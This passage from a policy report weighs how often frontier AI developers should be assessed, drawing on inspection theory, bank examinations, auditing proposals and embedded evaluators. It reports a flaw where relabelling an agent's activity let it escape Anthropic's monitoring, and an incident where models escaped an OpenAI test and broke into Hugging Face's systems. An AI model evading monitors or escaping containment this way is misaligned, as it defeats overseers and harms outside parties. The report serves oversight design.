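Meister and colleagues also review earlier work in which event-based control performs worse than fixed timing once the network loses enough messages. A lost message is much like a missed trigger, because the receiver treats silence as a sign that nothing has changed. Under a fixed schedule, the receiver would detect that a message was missing.

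### When the firm knows the inspection date

A company, unlike a machine, might behave better because it is about to be inspected. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, ask how a regulator should time inspections when a firm responds to the schedule. If the date is predictable, the firm can make an effort shortly beforehand and relax afterwards, which they call "window dressing". An AI developer that expected an inspection every December could move staff to reviewing safety logs in November and return them to product work in January.

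In their model, a firm's quality is either high or low and changes at random, but the firm can make high quality more likely through effort. The regulator cannot see this effort, but it can pay for an inspection that reveals the firm's current quality to the public. The firm earns more when the public believes its quality is high. The regulator wants the firm to make full effort at all times and commits to an inspection plan in advance.

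The firm will do so only if the next inspection is always close enough to matter. The exact condition is that, at every time *t* before the next inspection at time *T*,

E[e^(−(*r*+λ)(*T*−*t*))] ≥ *k*(*r*+λ)/λ

Here *r* is the rate at which the firm discounts future income, λ is how fast quality can change, and *k* is the cost of effort compared with the value of a good reputation. The left side shrinks as the next inspection gets further away, because today's effort may no longer affect quality by then.

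If *r* = 0.1, λ = 0.9 (both per year) and *k* = 0.45, the right side is 0.5. Predictable inspections must then come at least every 8.3 months to keep the firm from relaxing just after each one. Random inspections need to come only once every 12 months on average, because the next could come at any time. If quality can change three times as fast, the intervals fall to about 3.3 months for predictable inspections and 4.9 months for random ones.

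Random inspections are therefore the cheapest way to keep a firm working, but an inspector may arrive a week after the last visit and learn almost nothing. A regulator that mainly wants information does better to wait until its knowledge is uncertain enough to be worth updating, which favors fixed dates. If it wants both to keep firms working and to gain information, the best plan is to leave each firm uninspected for a fixed period, then inspect some firms at once and the others at random times.

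Varas and colleagues give restaurant hygiene as an example of random inspections and aircraft maintenance as an example of periodic ones. A common aircraft check is due every 400 to 600 flight hours, so the interval depends on use rather than the calendar. AI supervision resembles both. As with aircraft, supervisors need information about dangers that even a well-meaning developer might miss. But a developer under pressure to launch also has reasons to cut corners.

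Several of the model's assumptions fit AI poorly. Tests do not fully reveal an AI model's dangers, and some assessments are confidential, so they cannot affect a developer's reputation with the public. The model also leaves out fines, which according to the paper would generally favor fixed dates. The result applies to the supervisor's checks rather than the self-assessment, because a company cannot surprise itself. US insurance commissioners could already apply the result, because they can request the documents behind an ORSA at any time.

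The regulator's ability to commit to its plan also matters. A regulator that supervises many firms can show that it inspects a certain share of them each year. With only a handful of AI developers, nobody could easily tell whether the regulator was keeping a promise to inspect at random. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) models a regulator that cannot bind itself in advance and a firm that can report its own breaches. In this model, predictable inspections achieve the highest compliance, and the regulator suspends them while the firm is reporting a breach. Theory therefore gives a reason to be wary of fixed dates when supervisors can credibly use surprise inspections, but no general reason to avoid them.

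### Evidence from bank examinations

Bank examinations provide data on how timing affects supervision. In a US examination, officials visit the bank, check its records and rate it from 1 (best) to 5. The rating was called CAMEL, after the five areas it covered, and became CAMELS when regulators added a sixth in 1997.

Hirtle and Lopez (1999) used ratings from 1989 to 1995 to study how long the information from a bank examination remains useful. They predicted each new rating first from the bank's latest financial figures alone, then from those figures and its previous rating. If the previous rating improved the prediction, examiners' private information was still of some use. *How Frequently Should Banks Be Examined?* (Lopez, 1999) explains the method in more detail.

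The old rating stayed useful for 6 to 12 quarters (one and a half to three years), but for only 3 to 6 quarters at banks with poor ratings. Information also went out of date faster in 1990 and 1991, when the industry was under stress. These figures are upper limits, because an old rating has lost all its value by the end of the period and examiners should come back before then. Lopez therefore considers yearly examinations, which US law has required since 1991, to be reasonable.

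Rezende and Wu (2013), in *The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance*, tested whether more frequent examinations make banks safer. Supervisors examine risky banks more often, so simply comparing banks would mislead. Rezende and Wu therefore used a rule that lets healthy banks below a size limit go 18 months between examinations instead of 12. The limit was $250 million in assets and later $500 million. Banks just below it waited about 98 days longer between examinations than similar banks just above it. The table gives the estimated effect of shortening the interval by 100 days, using data from 1994 to 2012.

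| Measure | Effect in percentage points | Average bank |
|---|---|---|
| Non-performing loans, as a share of loans | −0.64 | About 1% |
| Loans written off, as a share of loans | −0.09 | About 0.4% |
| Money set aside for loan losses, as a share of loans | −0.16 | About 0.4% |
| Return on equity | +1.68 | About 12% |

Most of the improvement in loans remained three years later, but the effect on profits did not. The effect on loans is surprisingly large. If it continued at the same rate, shortening the interval by 200 days would remove more bad loans than the average bank has, so the effect must weaken at some point. The estimate also applies mainly to banks near the size limits. Emmons (2012) commented in *Discussion of “The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance”* that an earlier version of the study provides no general evidence about large US banks or banks in other countries.

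Other studies find effects in the same direction. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) finds that banks took more risks, grew faster and became more likely to fail after a cut in supervision that their own behavior had not caused. The failures also cost more because supervisors took longer to close insolvent banks. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* compares similar banks and finds that those receiving more supervisory attention had less risky loans without lower growth or profits. However, both studies concern the amount of supervision, not just the interval between visits.

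US regulators still lengthened the interval for some banks in 2018, when they made well-rated banks with up to $3 billion in assets eligible for the 18-month cycle. They reasoned that the longer interval should not make small banks with relatively simple risks appreciably more likely to fail (ABA Banking Journal, 2018). Rezende and Wu's results give some reason to doubt this, but the reasoning would not apply to a frontier AI developer anyway, because its risks are neither simple nor well understood.

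These studies apply only partly to AI. They measure visits by outside examiners, so they don't show that a company would become safer by assessing itself more often. Rezende and Wu had data on thousands of banks and could count bad loans afterwards. Nobody could run the same study on frontier AI developers, because there are only a few of them and the worst outcomes have not happened. The numbers of quarters don't apply either, because the banks in the sample changed much more slowly than AI models do. Among AI developers, as among banks, information probably goes out of date faster at firms in trouble and in periods of rapid change, so one interval is unlikely to suit every developer.

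Researchers could also apply Hirtle and Lopez's method to AI, testing whether a developer's previous risk rating predicts its next one better than public test scores alone do. Anthropic had published only two full Risk Reports by August 2026, so such a test would need several more years of reports or many more developers.

### What more frequent assessment costs

The time that assessments take is the reason not to run them as often as possible. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic aimed to finish comprehensive tests within about a month. A team working at that speed would spend a twelfth of its year on testing under a yearly schedule, a third under a quarterly one, and all of it under a monthly one.

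Some evidence also takes longer to collect than a short cycle allows. In May 2025 Anthropic added safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that its models posed a low risk of helping with certain weapons. More than nine months later, after a large randomized trial, Karnofsky wrote that there was still no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Repeating quick tests every month would not have settled the question. Anthropic gave a similar reason in 2024 for moving from three-month to six-month evaluations.

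More reports can also mean more repetition. GovAI notes that Anthropic's Risk Reports overlap with its system cards, since both describe the ways a model could cause harm, the test results and the safeguards. If Anthropic published Risk Reports every month, most of the text would probably stay the same, and readers could easily miss the few paragraphs that had changed.

Karnofsky warns that rigid commitments can divert safety staff from their most important work, and that people who find a requirement unreasonable may comply with its wording but ignore its purpose. He led the change to a more flexible policy, so he has an interest in defending it. But he also favors Risk Reports every three to six months, so his argument does little to support a yearly schedule.

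Qualified evaluators are scarce too. Federal bank regulators employed more than 10,000 people on supervision and related work around 2010, at a cost of more than $2 billion a year, according to Rezende and Wu. AI has nothing comparable, and METR already leaves some new models unmeasured. Liberty Street Economics (2016), the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, notes that even bank supervisors have to send their staff where they are most useful. Lopez recounts that some agencies cut examinations from once a year to once every two years in the 1980s to save on staff. They had to return to more frequent examinations when banks ran into trouble later in the decade.

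A simple calculation shows how cost and speed combine. Suppose each assessment costs *c*, and out-of-date information does harm in proportion to the average variance of the gap between actual and assessed risk. If that variance grows by *s* each month, an assessment every *T* months has a total monthly cost of *c*/*T* + *wsT*/2, where *w* is the harm per unit of variance. The total is lowest when

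*T* = √(2*c*/(*ws*))

The best interval is therefore inversely proportional to the square root of the speed. If 12 months suits an insurer, and the variance at an otherwise similar AI developer grows nine times as fast, the developer should assess itself every 4 months, not every 6 weeks as it would if the interval shrank in direct proportion to speed. If each assessment also costs four times as much because models are harder to test, the best interval rises to 8 months. If the possible harm is four times as great too, it falls back to 4 months. Nobody can yet measure these quantities well for AI, but under the formula, fast progress alone does not determine the right interval, and cheaper tests could justify a shorter one even if progress slowed.

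## Mixed schedules and continuous assessment

The formula for the best interval covers a single quantity, but a developer's risks depend on many things that change at different speeds. Suppose a company's decision-making changes a sixteenth as fast as its models' abilities. If costs and possible harm are equal, the best interval for reviewing decision-making is four times as long. A company that should assess its models every three months could then review its decision-making once a year. Recent proposals split assessments by speed of change, and some add evaluators who stay at the company permanently.

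### Matching the schedule to the rate of change

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors check developers' safety claims against confidential information. The paper sorts what the auditors examine by how fast it changes.

| What auditors examine | Examples | Schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-moving parts of the organization | Governance, safety culture, rules for releases, incident response, security | A deep review once or twice a year |
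| Decisions and events | Training runs, releases, later changes to a model, incidents | A review of each one |
| Behavior that changes all the time | The model's responses to customers' software, its settings, patterns of use | Automated monitoring that raises alerts |

A developer may claim that its model will not help customers attack computer networks. Whether this is true depends on who can order stronger safeguards, what the latest training taught the model, and whether the filters are running today. A yearly review may be enough to check who has that authority, but it is a poor guide to the effects of training and cannot show whether the filters are running today. Brundage and colleagues want a lead auditor to combine the evidence on all three, gathered on different schedules, before judging the claim. They would also check more often where an error would do more damage or where the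 evidence is weak.

### Assessments that expire

An ORSA remains an insurer's latest assessment until the insurer replaces it, no matter how much has changed. Brundage and colleagues want audit conclusions to lapse instead. Each conclusion would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the model. It would also define which changes are material. If a condition failed, the auditor would flag or downgrade the conclusion until a review was complete, an arrangement they call live certification. A simpler method is a time limit, after which the conclusion lapses even if nothing has changed.

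Live certification and time limits work best together. Suppose an auditor concludes on 1 March that a model is safe to sell to businesses as long as it cannot browse the web, and the developer adds browsing on 20 April. Under live certification the conclusion lapses that day, but a 90-day limit alone would leave it valid until 30 May. If the developer doesn't disclose the change and monitoring doesn't detect it, however, only the time limit will end the conclusion.

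Other industries already do something similar. Organizations with an information security certificate must keep their controls working and fix weaknesses as conditions change. An aviation company must apply to amend its approval if a change means it no longer meets the requirements.

Live certification is harder for AI, where changes are frequent and often gradual. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on what should trigger re-certification, including how large a change in capability would have to be. This is a serious gap, because certificates would soon mean little if every small update voided them, and would mislead readers if they stayed valid through too many updates. They propose investing in automated monitoring and studying further which changes are material, and they warn auditors not to overreact to announced changes.

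A lapse also needs consequences. If customers and regulators treat an expired conclusion like a valid one, the developer has little reason to renew it. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments include audits in their purchasing rules. A contract that required a current audit would give the developer some reason to renew before the expiry date.

### Planning audits and carrying them out

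A company can also check itself through an internal audit team, which examines the company's controls and reports to the board separately from the staff it examines. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes planning frequency, how often the team decides which areas to audit, from execution frequency, how often it audits each area.

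A company can complete its audits on schedule and still overlook a growing risk. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that people were still closely directing the cyberattacks that used its model. By November, it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. An audit team that fixed its plan in July and kept to it might have finished every audit on time while neglecting the risk that had grown fastest.

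Professional standards require internal auditors to reassess the risks behind their plan at least yearly, and the accompanying guidance recommends a review at least every quarter. For frontier AI developers, Gomez and colleagues consider a yearly plan with periodic updates the minimum. Updating a plan takes little work, mostly by the chief auditor, while an audit also takes up the time of the people whose work it covers. Gomez and colleagues compare four options for carrying out the audits.

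| Option | Main advantage | Main drawback | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | Predictable and sustainable | Findings can be out of date months before the next audit | Governance and stable controls |
| Every three or six months | More current findings | Heavy work for auditors and the teams they examine | The highest-risk areas, or follow-up after a serious incident |
| Unscheduled | Results within six to eight weeks | Limited assurance, and disruption for teams already handling a problem | New risks that the plan omits |
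| Continuous, mostly automated | Problems come to light almost immediately | High initial cost, sensitive data, and tools that themselves need checking | Fast-changing technical controls |

Gomez and colleagues treat the yearly audit as a baseline because it is the professional norm for high-risk areas and teams can sustain it. They do not think AI risks stay stable for a year. Each audit requires interviews, documents and follow-up from engineers and safety staff, who would otherwise be working on the safeguards. Formal quarterly audits are rare even in other high-risk industries. Gomez and colleagues draw on practice elsewhere rather than trials at AI companies, so their baseline is better evidence of how often organizations can manage audits than of how often AI risks need them.

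The two papers disagree somewhat about security. Brundage and colleagues count it among the parts of a company that change slowly and can be reviewed once or twice a year. Gomez and colleagues expect findings about access controls and monitoring to go out of date faster than findings about governance, though more slowly than findings about models. A developer could sensibly review the security team's budget and authority every year and continuously check the settings the team manages.

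### Evaluators with standing access

In continuous assessment, people or tools with standing access to a company review it without a fixed start or end. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) recommends this for the risks of AI that developers use internally. An embedded evaluator works for an independent organization but has access similar to an employee's, usually in the company's offices.

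Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, explains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) why outside testers need more access. They have often received only the finished model, shortly before its public release. Testing at that stage misses earlier internal use and reveals little about whether the developer's own monitoring works.

In the first pilot, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic. The monitoring covered only activity that other software had labeled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Changing a single setting could give an agent's activity a different label and let it escape monitoring. Anthropic's automated monitoring could not have exposed this flaw, since the missing activity never reached it. METR thought the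 flaw would be very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure. METR also found a bug that left some agents unmonitored, which Anthropic fixed in less than 24 hours.

In July and August, the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research investigated an incident at OpenAI in which models had escaped from an internal test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The evaluators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six to resolve questions about their evidence. They could not query the model involved, and they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. A standing team would already have had legal agreements in place and known the systems, but it might still have lacked access to the model.

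Charnock and colleagues compare continuous assessment with three kinds of inspection in the United States. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, keeps examiners on site at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. In meat production, a federal inspector must be continuously present during slaughter for human food.

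These precedents show that a company can operate with inspectors on site. But those inspectors have legal authority, while an AI evaluator is there because the company agreed. The bank regulator also keeps a continuous presence only at the largest banks, which suggests that cost matters. And supervisors who are close to a firm may still fail to act on what they find, as happened at Silicon Valley Bank.

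For a developer that launches models often, repeated separate audits may not be much cheaper than continuous access with specialized technical checks, which might cost several million dollars a year. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that a basic audit lasting from several weeks to a few months costs $300,000 to $600,000. At that price, auditing each of the twelve models Anthropic launched for general use in the first eleven months of 2026 would have cost $3.6 million to $7.2 million, and many of the audits would have overlapped.

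Where continuous assessment is not yet possible, Charnock and colleagues suggest regular reviews, with extra ones after material changes or serious incidents. They are wary of reviews that require the developer's agreement each time, because the developer may agree when it expects good results. Unannounced visits would give a more accurate picture of ordinary work, but the developer might have to find staff at short notice or pause a training run.

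Under their proposal, evaluators would watch continuously but still publish detailed reports at least every quarter, which matches the usual interval for California's summaries of internal risk. Readers outside the company would therefore depend on a report that might be several months old, even if the evaluators knew about a problem the day it began.

### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by 15 October the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Сизов (2026) describes the terms in a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six METR researchers receive company laptops, office space and roughly the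 same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks, and compares the arrangement to that of resident bank examiners.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it considers them justified, as long as it does not reveal what they cover.

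METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, published on 5 November, had looser terms than the October arrangement, perhaps because the work began before Anthropic announced that arrangement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the work at about two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October, with about fifteen interviews. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which allowed it to remove much of the evidence. METR kept the right to disclose this and listed the important kinds of evidence that it could and could not discuss. The October arrangement's narrower categories will be a real improvement if Anthropic interprets them narrowly, but a broad reading of "architecture" could still allow it to remove a good deal.

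The same access let METR check one part of Anthropic's August Risk Report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. Outsiders could hardly raise this kind of disagreement over a trigger from public documents. The disagreement became public 113 days after the coverage date, so deep access did not by itself lead to quick publication.

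### OpenAI's pilots

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The protocols also cover on-site security, disputes, conflicts of interest and waiting periods before evaluators take certain jobs.

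Two of the evaluators have described their work. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says six of its staff will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine attempts to control them during training, tests and internal use. Apollo Research can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit research lab Transluce says it will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behavior.

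| Evaluator and company | Length | The company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, assessment published in November | 11 weeks | Could redact any non-public information |
| METR at Anthropic, arrangement announced in October | Ongoing | Can redact narrow categories, with no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | 4 months | Can redact confidential information and request a delay |
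| Transluce at OpenAI | 6 weeks | The same |

The two OpenAI pilots have end dates, so they are embedded but not continuous. A six-week review that began in mid-November would not cover a change made in January unless OpenAI extended the review.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the program as much more restrictive than that promise and reports researchers' worries that it falls short. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but finds that the agreements do not meet Altman's pledge. He thinks they may meet companies' weaker pledge in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent auditors or evaluators. A limited scope is reasonable for a pilot, but it means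 that an evaluator who notices a problem elsewhere in the company may have no right to pursue it.

### Capacity and independence

Few organizations can do this work, and Charnock and colleagues expect embedded assessments to take staff away from other research and pre-release testing. METR's assessment at Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks and addressed only one question. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to increase capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic also notes that nobody has settled how to pay for independent evaluation or what evaluators should be able to see.

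Gyges (2026) answers the question in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with a flat no, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges is right that Anthropic can revoke this authority, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. The evidence on METR's independence is more mixed. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those companies' staff. But METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, and it published a view of the early warning threshold that was inconvenient for the company.

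Evaluators who stay at a company for years may come to see things as its staff do. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators, as the nuclear regulator does, requiring them to wait before joining a developer, and having colleagues outside the company review their findings. But rotation needs more qualified people, and each newcomer has to learn the company's systems.

Auditors' dependence on client fees is a further difficulty. In other industries, an auditor's independence often comes into question when it gets more than 10 or 15 percent of its fees from one client. An auditor that worked only for frontier AI developers, all paying the same, would need at least seven clients to stay below 15 percent and eleven to stay below 10. There may not be that many developers. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that AI may need a higher limit, and they want researchers to find ways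 of paying auditors that do not depend on the audited company.

### An illustrative schedule

The following schedule is an illustration for a hypothetical developer and does not reproduce any law or company policy. It has five layers:

- a review of governance every year, covering the position on 31 December;
- a company-wide risk report every quarter, published within 30 days of its coverage date;
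- an assessment before each material release or internal deployment;
- a report within days of each serious incident;
- continuous monitoring, by software and by embedded evaluators.

| Layer | A failure it catches | A failure it leaves | Layer that should catch the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly governance review | The risk officer has no real power to stop a launch | A model released in March can break into networks | Assessment before release |
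| Quarterly risk report | Several small updates have added up to a large change | A much stronger model enters internal use the day after the coverage date | Assessment before internal deployment |
| Assessment before release or internal deployment | A new model has a dangerous ability that its safeguards cannot contain | The model behaves badly only after weeks of real use | Continuous monitoring |
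| Incident report | The supervisor does not know that a safeguard has failed | Nobody has noticed the incident | Continuous monitoring |
| Continuous monitoring | Someone has switched off a filter or given an agent extra access | Staff see the warnings but managers ignore them | Yearly governance review |

Suppose that on 10 May 2027 an engineer moves some customers to a new computer system, where the filter against questions about biological weapons does not run. Every night, software compares the live settings with those in the model's assessment, and it raises an alert on 11 May. The assessment lapses because one of its conditions has failed. The developer turns the filter on, reports the incident by 14 May, and reassesses the model before declaring the conclusion valid again.

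Now suppose nobody connected the monitoring software to the new system. No alert arrives, and nobody files an incident report because nobody knows about the incident. An embedded evaluator may find the gap by testing the monitoring. Otherwise, staff preparing the report for 30 June should find it in July, when they list every route by which customers reach the models and check that the filter runs on each. If they copy the previous quarter's list instead, the yearly review can still catch the mistake in January 2028 by examining how staff compile the list. The filter would then have been off for about eight months, less than the eleven months for which Anthropic ran contractors' exchanges without its bioweapons filters.

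The layers protect the developer only if they can fail separately. If the quarterly report takes its list of systems from the monitoring software, any system the software misses will also be missing from the report. The developer should have the risk team compile its list from another source, such as customer contracts or computing bills.

The table gives a rough estimate of where the work would go. In a sample plan, Gomez and colleagues allot 100 working days to an audit of cyber capability tests and 80 to an audit of incident response. The table uses the first figure for an assessment before release and the second for the governance review. The other figures are assumptions, including a working year of 220 days for a full-time employee.

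| Layer | Amount of work | Working days a year |
|---|---|---|
| Governance review | 1 review of 80 days | 80 |
| Quarterly risk reports | 4 reports of 60 days | 240 |
| Assessments before release or internal deployment | 10 assessments of 100 days | 1,000 |
| Incident reports | 6 reports of 10 days | 60 |
| Continuous monitoring | 3 full-time staff | 660 |
| Total | | 2,040 |

The total is a little over nine full-time staff, almost half of it for assessing particular models. A second governance review each year would add only 4 percent to the work, whereas five more material launches would add about 25 percent. The definition of "material" therefore affects the workload far more than the choice between one governance review and two. A developer trying to save money will be tempted to narrow that definition, so the embedded evaluators should see the updates it classified as immaterial as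 well as those it assessed.
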